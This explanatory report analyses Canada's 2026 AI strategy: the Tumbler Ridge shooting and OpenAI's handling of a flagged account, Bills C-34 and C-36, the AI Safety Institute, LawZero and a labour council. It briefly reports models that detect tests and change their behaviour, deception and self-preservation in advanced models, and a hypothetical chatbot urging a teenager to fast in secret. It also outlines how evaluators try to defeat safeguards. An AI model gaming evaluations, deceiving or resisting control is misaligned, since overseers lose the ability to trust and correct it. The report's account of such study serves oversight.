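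The polling evidence on jobs is weaker. The 2025 Abacus poll combined jobs with privacy and social stability, so it does not show how many people feared for their work. In April, a senator told Solomon that Statistics Canada had found no overall job losses from AI, but that employment was growing much more slowly among people aged 15 to 29 than among older workers. Youth unemployment stood at 13.8 percent. Solomon replied that too few businesses used AI for it to have affected employment much yet, but he said he was "deeply concerned" and pointed to training and apprenticeships.

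The second pillar, published two weeks later, follows the same approach. But the government was already thinking about skills in January, when, as Osman reported, Carney said that Canada would need "fundamental reforms" to education, training and social welfare to realize AI's potential. Worries about work probably helped to widen the strategy, but the change began before the spring meetings with unions.

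### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead inside the school, apparently by suicide, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the attack also injured 27 people.

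OpenAI's abuse-detection systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over possible violent intentions, and the company banned it. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The company contacted the police after the attack and publicly confirmed the ban on February 20.

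Solomon and three other ministers summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and afterwards called the meeting "disappointing". That week OpenAI revealed that the attacker had had a second account, and said it would report the first one to the police if it discovered it today, according to the news story *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Solomon then demanded a meeting with Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. He told the Senate that he had asked OpenAI to:

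- involve Canadian mental health and legal experts when it decides whether to report a user
- contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police directly
- review the accounts it had flagged over the past year
- let the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine its safety procedures

Altman has since said he is "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. The known facts show that OpenAI failed to report the account, but not that ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

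The Tumbler Ridge case did affect what Solomon said about regulation. In June 2025, when an interviewer asked how he would regulate AI, he said "No constraint has worked" and pointed to a voluntary code of conduct, according to Lunau. In April 2026, a senator raised Tumbler Ridge and asked whether companies would go on setting their own standards. Solomon described his dealings with OpenAI and said, "we will not rely simply on self‑regulation". He planned to wait for the safety institute to report to him before deciding what rules were needed. He explained his position by referring to the case, which is stronger evidence of its effect than the timing alone.

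He was also under pressure from his own party. Delegates at that month's Liberal convention had voted for a ban on AI chatbots for children under 16 and a similar ban on social media. In the Senate, Solomon was cautious about bans, warning that they could cut isolated young people off from support and that checking ages could mean collecting the data the government wanted to protect.

The shooting did not start the delay, since Solomon had missed his first deadline six weeks earlier. It could have contributed to the second delay, but on March 31 he blamed that one on other business and said the strategy was ready. The trust theme was already present before the shooting in "Trust first", "AI for all" and the government's bill against sexual deepfakes. The shooting more likely strengthened the case for safety measures, especially for chatbots. In the first pillar, ISED promises legal tools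 to make interactions with chatbots safe, though it does not mention the shooting there.

### Closer ties with countries that regulate

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair in technology and society at the University of Ottawa, offered a geopolitical explanation in CKOM's story. Canada may at first have worried about how the United States would react, because President Donald Trump opposes AI regulation. Carney has since sought closer relations with the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. "They're regulating. They're not afraid," Martin-Bariteau said. He said California and New York had also moved to regulate AI.

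In April a senator asked Solomon how cooperation with the European Union could influence Canada's approach to AI standards and oversight. Solomon talked mainly about technological independence, shared research and joint investment. On safety, he said that Canada and Europe were learning from each other's laws, but that Europeans worried they had "overly constrained innovation" and might roll back some of their rules. He thus presented Europe's experience as at least partly a reason for caution about regulation.

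The timing does not support the geopolitical explanation either. At a Paris conference in June 2025, Solomon called for Canada and Europe to work together on AI, the same week he promised less emphasis on regulation. Canada has also signed AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which Global News describes as part of a search for cooperation and investment.

The strategy does not include a general AI law like the European Union's, which is some evidence that European allies did not push Canada toward stricter rules. Their influence is more plausible in technical standards, which the sixth pillar says Canada will align with those of trusted partners. But Solomon had already ruled out a purely Canadian approach in his first speech, calling it a "waste of time."

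## Privacy and online safety laws

The first pillar of AI for All contains four main legal promises: a new consumer privacy law, online safety laws, legal tools against deepfakes, and a continuing review of the law on the government's use of personal data. The government introduced the two largest measures, Bill C-34 (the Safe Social Media Act) and Bill C-36 (the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act), in Parliament within eleven days of the launch.

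| Measure | Main purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34, Safe Social Media Act | Safety duties for social media and chatbots | House of Commons heritage committee, with amendments expected in the new year (December 2026) |
| Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act | Rules for companies' use of personal data | Second reading in the House, still undecided in September 2026 |
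| Bill C-16, Protecting Victims Act | A ban on distributing sexual deepfakes, among other criminal law changes | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Privacy Act | Rules for federal bodies' use of personal data | Under review in June 2026, with no date for a bill |

Even after Parliament passes C-34, cabinet has to bring it into force and decide by regulation how many users a service must have before the duties apply. The government also has to set up a regulator, which officials expect to take 18 months, according to a Canadian Press interview with Solomon on CKPG Today.

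### Bill C-36 and personal data

Bill C-36 would replace the privacy part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the current law for companies. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as the third attempt in six years, after bills in 2020 and 2022 lapsed. The bill would apply to organizations that handle personal information in the course of business. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that, like PIPEDA, it would also cover some employee data. The employees covered are those of federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and railways.

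The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) defines personal information to include information that a company infers about someone. If a store infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, that inference counts as her personal information.

The strategy promised to "enshrine a fundamental right to privacy". C-36 recognizes that right in its purpose clause, in the same sentence as companies' need to use data for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* calls the recognition "purely rhetorical". That goes a little too far, because courts and regulators use purpose clauses to interpret unclear duties, but a person could not win a case on the clause alone.

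Consent is still the basic rule, but more than 30 sections of the bill let organizations use or disclose data without it, for purposes including fraud prevention, emergencies, ordinary business activities, and research and development. The CCLA says the business exceptions are too broad and the rules for "de-identified" data too loose. Companies de-identify data by removing direct identifiers such as names. Someone could still work out whom the data describes, so C-36 continues to treat it as personal information. The bill does not cover permanently anonymized data.

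**Children.** C-36 lists the data of anyone under 18 as an example of sensitive information, which companies must handle to a higher standard. The regulator must also consider "the best interests of children" in all its work (DLA Piper, 2026). Parents can exercise a child's privacy rights unless the child is able to exercise them personally and wants to. A mature 16-year-old could ask a company to delete her data without going through her parents.

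**Surveillance pricing** means setting a person's price using data about them, such as charging more to someone whose browsing history suggests urgency. The strategy promised to stop inappropriate uses of it. The government's background document on C-36 mentions the practice, but the bill does not specify how its rules apply to it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Canada Has a Precedent to Regulate Surveillance Pricing*. Any limits would probably rest on the general rule that companies may use data only for appropriate purposes, which the CCLA points out has been in federal privacy law for 25 years.

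Solomon plans to have the new regulator issue guidance on which pricing practices break the law, and people could then complain. He rejected a simple ban because it might penalize members of store rewards programs. The concern is reasonable, but his plan leaves the hardest decision to the regulator. FIPA headlined the same interview *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*.

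**Automated decisions.** C-36 covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from a simple scoring formula to a neural network, so a bank could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever its software recommends. Companies would have to disclose that they use such systems, and section 63 deals with explanations and human review, according to Gowling WLG. These rules help a person question a decision afterwards but do not require a company to test its system for bias before using it.

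**Enforcement.** The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, an independent officer of Parliament, investigates complaints against companies but cannot fine them under PIPEDA. In 2021 the office found that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had broken the law by collecting billions of photos from the internet. The office could only recommend that the company delete its photos of Canadians.

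Under C-36, a new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner would take over oversight of companies. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* adds that the government has dropped the separate privacy tribunal it proposed in 2022. The new commissioner would investigate complaints, negotiate agreements with companies and issue notices of contravention. Companies that break the law could also face financial penalties up to a maximum set in the bill.

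The new commissioner would work within the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. This appears to be the commission that C-34 would create, with a longer name and a privacy division, so enforcement of C-36 probably depends on C-34. Otherwise, C-36 is "substantially similar" to the privacy part of the 2022 bill, according to Osler's *Guide to the PPCDA* (2026).

### Bill C-34 and chatbots

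The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) is mainly a social media law, but it has a separate division for chatbots. It defines a chatbot service as a publicly available AI system that converses in a human-like way and could simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. The system only has to be capable of simulating such a relationship, so the definition should include general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. Cabinet can exempt systems that serve a single purpose, which might include a store's customer service bot.

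The duties apply to chatbots with enough users, and to smaller ones that cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk. Their operators would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, which the bill limits to seven kinds, including incitement to violence and content that induces a child to self-harm
- make the chatbot break off a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff
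- reduce the risk that it poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages self-harm or violence, or manipulates users into an unhealthy attachment
- give users a way to flag problems and a person to contact
- file and publish a digital safety plan that assesses the risks and the company's measures against them

The crisis duty is the most precise of these. Elsewhere the bill requires "adequate" measures, but it does not define "adequate" for chatbots, as the blogger arcanistzed noted in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. For social media, C-34 requires the regulator to consider how well the measures work, the size of the service and what the operator can afford. The chatbot sections have no such list. They also lack the clause that protects social media users' expression from disproportionate limits.

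In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 an important first step whose effect depends on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants Ottawa to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). C-34 covers manipulation only when it builds an emotional attachment that may cut a user off from other people or from reality, so it would not cover sycophancy such as endorsing a user's reckless investment.

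C-34 also addresses when a company should alert the police, a question raised by the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The regulator must issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The safety plan must describe the company's own criteria for notifying them, "if any", so a company could apparently have no criteria and still comply, unless later regulations on emergencies require more.

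The regulator could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose fines of up to $20 million or 5 percent for the most serious offences, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the regulator's maximum penalty would be $300 million.

### The social media ban

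Most of the debate in Parliament has been about a different part of C-34, the minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The age limit does not apply to chatbots, and a platform can get an exemption by satisfying the regulator that it protects children adequately.

Law professor Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) argues that the government would ban first and exempt later, if at all. A Conservative member told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start its work. In the meantime, millions of Canadians would have to prove their age to platforms that might later be exempt. MediaPolicy.ca explains that platforms would use search and posting history to confirm that most adults are old enough, while people close to 16 would have to show photo identification or submit to a face scan.

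Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor, advised the heritage committee to delay the ban until the regulator can review safety plans. Cabinet might be able to delay it without an amendment, because the ban applies only to platforms that cabinet names in regulations. A delay might also help in court. According to MediaPolicy.ca, a blanket ban is vulnerable to a freedom of expression challenge, and a similar challenge succeeded in France.

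Other witnesses want broader changes. OpenMedia asked for a more independent regulator, safety plans that also protect users' rights, and a new approach to age checks, according to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate content, closer to the one in criminal law. C-34 does not order platforms to delete hate speech, but critics fear large fines would lead them to delete too much.

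### Deepfakes and the government's own data

Canada's Criminal Code already prohibits sharing a real intimate image without the person's consent. The Protecting Victims Act would extend this ban to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos, now often made with AI. A person who posts a fake nude of a classmate could then face prosecution.

Because a prosecution does not take an image down, C-34 would require social media platforms to block real and fake intimate images within 24 hours after a user flags them, unless the flag is frivolous or repeats an earlier one. If the platform refused, the victim could complain to the regulator, which could order removal. The rule would cover a fake only if viewers would probably mistake it for a real recording, so it would exclude an obvious cartoon. It also would not apply to private messages, where a classmate might well share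 such an image.

One bill uses criminal law to punish people who distribute deepfakes, while C-34 makes platforms responsible for limiting their spread. Neither bans all deepfakes. C-34 requires social media companies to take measures to label other realistic fakes, such as a false video of a politician.

The 1983 Privacy Act governs how federal departments and agencies handle personal information. In AI for All, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises only to "continue its review", with attention to transparency, privacy and international standards, and sets no deadline. C-36 would not cover those departments and agencies because it regulates commercial activity.

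A federal directive on automated decisions requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, but ministers can change this internal policy without Parliament. The strategy calls for much wider use of AI in public services, so the law on government data may fall further behind while the review continues.

### A teenager harmed by a chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old who has confided in a chatbot for months tells it that she wants to lose weight quickly. It advises her to stop eating for several days and hide this from her parents, and she ends up in hospital. Suppose also that both bills have passed unchanged and that the chatbot has enough users for C-34 to apply.

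The company's main duty is under section 49 of C-34, on harmful content. The bill's definition includes content that advocates disordered eating and could cause a child to develop an eating disorder. The company must have adequate measures to reduce that risk, but a single bad answer does not prove them inadequate. The regulator would have to examine how the company tested the chatbot, what protections it had for minors and whether it had ignored earlier warnings.

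The crisis duty may not help her, because it applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to seriously injure someone, and a wish to lose weight is not clearly any of these. If the chatbot had claimed to be a dietitian or drawn her away from her friends, section 53 on harmful behaviour could also apply.

The girl could flag the conversation to the company, which would have to confirm that it received the flag. C-34 would also require a social media company, but not a chatbot company, to tell her what it did in response. She, her parents or anyone else in Canada could also write to the regulator. Employees of the company could write too, and ask the regulator to keep their names secret.

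The regulator could then investigate, order the company to comply and impose a penalty. But C-34 calls these letters "submissions" and does not entitle the sender to a decision. The family could not file a formal complaint, because the bill reserves those for two kinds of social media content: child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

Under C-36, the girl could ask the company to delete her conversations, or complain if it misused her data, for instance by using it to advertise diet products to her. Her parents could act for her if she were unable or unwilling. The bill covers how the company handles her information, so it would not make the advice itself unlawful.

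Several things remain uncovered:

- **Compensation:** Penalties under C-34 go to the government, and the bill's remedies do not include damages for victims. The family would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.
- **Ordinary bad advice:** If the chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller by mistake, without posing as a doctor or encouraging self-harm, none of the listed harms would clearly apply.
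- **Small services:** An obscure companion app would have no duties until cabinet designated it.
- **Devices:** C-34 covers chatbots available through a website or application. A talking toy might escape the definition, as arcanistzed argues.

As of December 2026 she would have none of the new protections, only PIPEDA and the ordinary right to sue.

### What AIDA would have covered

AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems whether or not they involved social media or a misuse of personal data. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor the system and report serious harm to the minister. The original text left "high-impact" to be defined in regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed seven categories, including hiring, access to services, health care and policing, along with duties for general-purpose models.

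| Use of AI | AIDA, with the 2023 proposals | C-34 and C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Assess and reduce bias before and during use | Rules on explanation and review, mainly for federally regulated employers |
| Deciding who gets a loan | Assess and reduce bias before and during use | Limits on data use, rules on explanation and review |
| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | General duties to assess and reduce risk | Specific duties, including a crisis response |
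| A general-purpose model sold to other companies | Duties before release | No specific duties for the model's developer |
| A federal department's AI system | Excluded | Excluded |

Hiring is the clearest gap. A supermarket that rejects applicants with a biased AI tool would generally fall outside C-36 because provinces regulate its employment practices. Human rights law would still prohibit the discrimination, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect it and find evidence. AIDA would have required the company to check its tool for bias.

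The new approach is stronger on chatbots, because AIDA had no rule as concrete as C-34's duty to interrupt a conversation and direct the user to human help. AIDA also exempted federal institutions, so it did little to address concerns about government use of AI.

### One AI law or several

Supporters of separate laws argue that AI is too varied for one set of rules. A chatbot used by a teenager and software that approves loans can both do harm, but they need different safeguards and expertise. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* notes that the government chose this approach in the strategy. The Clearview case partly supports using separate laws, because a privacy law written long before modern facial recognition was broad enough to prohibit what the company did. The law failed at enforcement, which C-36 would strengthen.

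Business groups such as Build Canada, whose chair opposed a return of AIDA during the consultation, have another reason to prefer narrow laws. Broad ones could burden firms whose use of AI poses little risk. A small company that uses AI to schedule deliveries would have few duties under C-34 or the automated decision rules in C-36. But AIDA's heaviest duties would not have applied to that company either, so this is a stronger objection to AIDA's vagueness than to a general law limited to risky uses.

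The argument against separate laws is that some harms fall outside the subjects Parliament has chosen. The CCLA welcomes C-36's stronger enforcement and its transparency rule for algorithms, but says the bill fails to address well-documented harms from AI. A general law could require companies to check for these harms in advance, even when nobody has misused personal data.

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, wanted privacy law to do more to prevent harm. In his 2023 submission on the previous bill, he asked Parliament to recognize privacy as a fundamental right, protect children's best interests and require privacy assessments of high-risk projects. C-36 adopts versions of the first two requests but has no section on privacy assessments. Adding one would catch some risky AI systems before release without reviving AIDA, but only those that use personal information.

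The choice of regulator is also in dispute. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026) reports that Geist and others have noted the shift from the Privacy Commissioner to a larger body with several mandates. A single commission could handle a case like the teenager's without sending the family to one office about the advice and another about the data. But it would also have to launch a social media ban, review safety plans and write the guidance on surveillance pricing while taking over privacy work from an office that already has investigators and decades of experience.

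## Testing and certifying AI systems

Neither Bill C-34 nor Bill C-36 would require an independent test of an AI model before its release. In AI for All, the government leaves such testing to the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which depends on the cooperation of the companies it examines. The first pillar also includes plans for a trust label, technical standards and watermarks on AI-made content, but gives few details on how any of them would work.

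### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The government created CAISI, an office within ISED, in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for Evan Solomon, does not include the institute's staff count. Much of the research happens elsewhere. CIFAR gives grants to academics, and the National Research Council, a federal research organization, works with CAISI on projects the government chooses.

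The first ten CIFAR grants, in June 2025, went to speculative projects on topics such as misinformation and models that follow human values. Two longer projects began in November. One deals with AI-made material in the Canadian justice system, and the other with models that handle some dialects worse than others. CAISI has also started 13 projects with the National Research Council on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

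CAISI belongs to a network of similar institutes from ten jurisdictions and, with Australia, leads the network's research on AI-made content. In July 2025 it joined the UK's AI Security Institute in a $1 million research program on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A year later it agreed to exchange information with its South Korean counterpart, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments renewed their partnership and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (ISED, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

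The institute has less to show in published evaluations. The test results that ISED mentions are joint ones that CAISI and its partners released at a Paris summit in February 2025. CAISI has also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual project led by Britain and Singapore. The institute's web page, ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, has a section for findings and best practices that contains one blog post, dated July 8, 2026, advising evaluators on what to disclose.

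In the strategy, ISED promises another $50 million for CAISI to track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". ISED does not specify how many years the money will cover. If it covers five years, as the first grant does, CAISI would have about $20 million a year until the first grant runs out around 2029.

### How a model evaluation works

An evaluation starts with a specific risk, because nobody can test whether a model is safe in general. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. They first decide what result would worry them, such as success against a practice network that normally takes a professional to breach.

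Evaluators then need access to the model. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, but it may still be able to carry them out, and someone may later find a way around the safeguards. Evaluators therefore also want a version without safeguards, early enough for the developer to fix what they find. Only the developer can supply that version, unless the model itself has been published.

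The evaluators run the model many times against the practice network, vary their instructions and try to defeat the model's safeguards. Their report should state which version they tested, what tools the model had and how many attempts they made, because two failed attempts are little evidence that the model can't do the task.

Even a cooperative developer can't remove every source of error from testing. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A model may also have seen the test questions in its training data, a problem known as data contamination. This is one reason for what the report calls an "evaluation gap" between test results and real performance (BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety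 report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*). Because of these problems, a test that finds dangerous behaviour is stronger evidence than one that finds none.

Without a developer's cooperation, evaluators may have to wait for a model's public release and test it as ordinary customers. Britain's institute, which has more testing experience than Canada's, ran into this problem in September 2026. Anthropic reportedly left it out of the pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

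Foreign governments can also cut off access to AI models. In June, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Canadians could use Fable again by July 2 (Riehl, 2026, *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*). During such a ban, a Canadian evaluator without a special arrangement could not test the affected models at all.

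### What CAISI can demand from developers

CAISI appears to have no legal power over developers. ISED describes CAISI's work as research, testing and guidance, and mentions no authority to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company.

ISED names only one agreement between the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) and a developer, a memorandum of understanding with Cohere on safety research and testing, and does not say whether it includes access to models before release. The American institute has gone further. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI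 (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). The American agreements are also voluntary, but they set the terms of access in advance.

Canada had to ask OpenAI for access after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. On March 4, Solomon said he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). By April 10, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Solomon, who promised "accountability" in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

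Reading OpenAI's protocols could show when its staff are supposed to call the police, but not how ChatGPT answers someone who is planning an attack. The institute's web page does not list a report on OpenAI.

OpenAI changed its practice, writing in a letter to Solomon that its criteria now allow it to contact the police about users who never mention a target, a method or a time. CAISI can advise the minister on whether that is enough, but it can't order the company to do more. Under C-34, the new digital regulator would get the power to issue orders.

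### Certification, standards and watermarks

Certification is an independent body's confirmation that a product or organization meets a standard, usually given as a label. Accreditation is the check on the certifiers, and Canada's main accreditation body is the Standards Council of Canada, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning Signal from Noise* (2023) explains.

Canada already has one such scheme for AI. In 2025 the council accredited a first company, MHM Advisory, to certify organizations under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the standard covers an organization's policies, roles and risk controls rather than a single tool. A company could therefore hold the certificate and still sell an unreliable chatbot.

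The proposed Canada Trusted AI Certification program has a harder job, because ISED wants it to help people identify trustworthy products. If certifiers check only the company's procedures, buyers will overestimate what the label covers. Products also change. If a school board buys a certified tutoring program and the supplier replaces the underlying model a month later, someone has to decide whether the certificate is still valid. Some also want the program to cover more than technical safety. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Trust through Governance* recommends requiring UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, partly to involve affected communities.

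ISED also promises to renew funding for the Standards Council's AI program, which helps write the standards that certifiers need. The council and Statistics Canada opened an online hub in May 2025 to help small firms navigate AI and data standards, according to AI Governance Tracker. The funding serves exporters as well as consumers, because a Canadian company that meets an international standard may not have to prove the same thing again in each foreign market.

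Watermarking marks AI-made content so that software can recognize it later. An image generator can change pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see, and a text generator can favour certain words according to a secret rule. A detector then looks for the pattern. The method works only if the developer builds it in, so someone who makes a fake video of a politician can choose a tool that adds no mark. Heavy editing or paraphrasing can also erase the mark. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't prove that a photo or video is real.

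CPA Ontario's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* calls certification and watermarking the strategy's two novel proposals for transparency. They are also among its vaguest.

| Measure | What the government has decided | What it has not specified in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of CAISI | $50 million and three purposes | The period, the models it will test, how it will get access |
| Trusted AI Certification | To create a program for AI products | The criteria, the certifier, the budget, the start date |
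| Standards Council's AI program | To renew its funding | The sum and the period |
| Watermarking | To "work on" it | The method, and whether developers will have to use it |
| Cyber threats from advanced AI | To work with leading developers and allies | Which companies, and on what terms |

### LawZero

CAISI studies models built by others, while LawZero, a non-profit, is trying to build a different kind of model. Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, started LawZero because of what it calls evidence of deception and self-preservation in the most advanced models.

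LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would have no memory or goals of its own and would act as a check on other models, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. If a company's AI agent was about to delete a set of records, for example, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the deletion was to do harm, and the company could block it if the risk were too high. Bengio thinks a system with no goals has no reason to deceive its users. Even if he is right, the system would have to predict harm accurately in situations nobody has tested, and developers would have to choose to install it.

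In a February 2026 joint declaration, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On September 16, the two countries announced $300 million for LawZero. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

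Sources differ on the exact commitment. LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" $300 million, while a later report by Sitka Media, a British Columbia news outlet, puts the two countries' investment at $150 million. The lower figure may be Canada's share, since it is exactly half. If so, Ottawa has promised LawZero more than it has given CAISI in both funding rounds combined.

That is a lot of money to risk on one approach. LawZero became a non-profit to protect itself from "market and government pressures", but two governments now supply most of its known funding. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, donated computing resources in July (LawZero, 2026). LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, also sat on the task force that advised Solomon on the strategy. CAISI or another outside body should check LawZero's results, though none of this makes the research less worthwhile.

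### The dispute over severe risks

On the day of the launch, Ha (2026) wrote in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* that the plan did not explain in any detail how the government would protect Canadians from AI's possible harms. The omission is greatest for the most severe risks, such as people losing control of an advanced system. In the first pillar, ISED discusses bias, deepfakes, disinformation and cyber threats, but not loss of control. Elsewhere, it treats the public's fear that AI threatens humanity only as a sign of low trust.

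In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Solomon said that the government was following the situation closely and that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). He called a meeting of like-minded ministers on September 18. Three days later, Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations, according to ISED. Solomon then discussed a new international safety organization with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In November, Canada signed a declaration on AI safety and security with other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration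 on AI safety and security*).

Solomon gave his fullest answer on November 10, when a reporter in Vancouver asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, quotes him calling the alignment problem "a real concern". Solomon listed the privacy bill, the new digital regulator, the money for CAISI, LawZero and a proposed Technology Stability Board, through which countries would cooperate on testing and releasing models. He also noted that companies already need approval to sell a medical device that uses AI.

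Parts of that answer don't address the concern. A right to delete personal data would not stop an AI system from acting against its developer's wishes, and Canada has no approval process for general-purpose models like the one it has for medical devices. CAISI, LawZero and the proposed board do address the concern, but CAISI relies on voluntary access, LawZero's system is still in development, and the board does not yet exist. The law firm BLG (2026) describes the strategy's approach as "distributed governance", with oversight spread over several existing areas of law. Under that arrangement, no Canadian body is responsible for deciding whether an advanced model is safe enough to release.

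The government's best defence is that Canada has only one company that builds foundation models, the large models behind many AI products, so the country can't control on its own how American companies train theirs. Research and international agreements might achieve more than a Canadian law. But in C-34 the government is already proposing duties for foreign chatbots with Canadian users. Parliament could also make independent testing a condition of offering an advanced model in Canada, though some developers might stay away.

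## Workers and the AI and Labour Advisory Council

An AI system that passes every safety test can still eliminate jobs or let employers monitor workers all day. In May 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon promised unions a permanent AI and Labour Advisory Council to advise him on such effects. It had met for the first time by early October. The council gives unions regular access to him, but it has no known power over employers. The federal labour law that unions most want to change covers only about 6 percent of Canadian employees.

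### How the council came about

Solomon met in late April with unions including the Teamsters, CUPE and UFCW, a union of food and retail workers, and announced the council the following week. He told BetaKit that he wanted to stay in regular contact with labour leaders. On May 7 he said at a Toronto conference that the government was about to set up the council. Hemmadi noted that workers in telecommunications and the public service had already called for limits on how their employers could use AI.

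Solomon said the unions asked about skills training, the transparency of algorithms, human review of automated decisions and the use of AI on job sites. He said their first priority was for Canada to keep control of the technology, which was also one of the government's themes. In their published demands, the unions give more space to surveillance, dismissals and notice of new systems.

Solomon's office tasked the council with advising on AI's effects on the labour market, informing rules that affect workers and acting as a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry". The office said more details would come with the strategy.

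AI for All came out four weeks later and does not mention the council. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada writes in it that workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. The department also promises "Workforce Alliances", in which unions, employers, governments and colleges would identify skills gaps in six sectors. Those alliances concern the supply of trained workers, so they would not give unions a say in whether an employer buys monitoring software.

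### The first meeting

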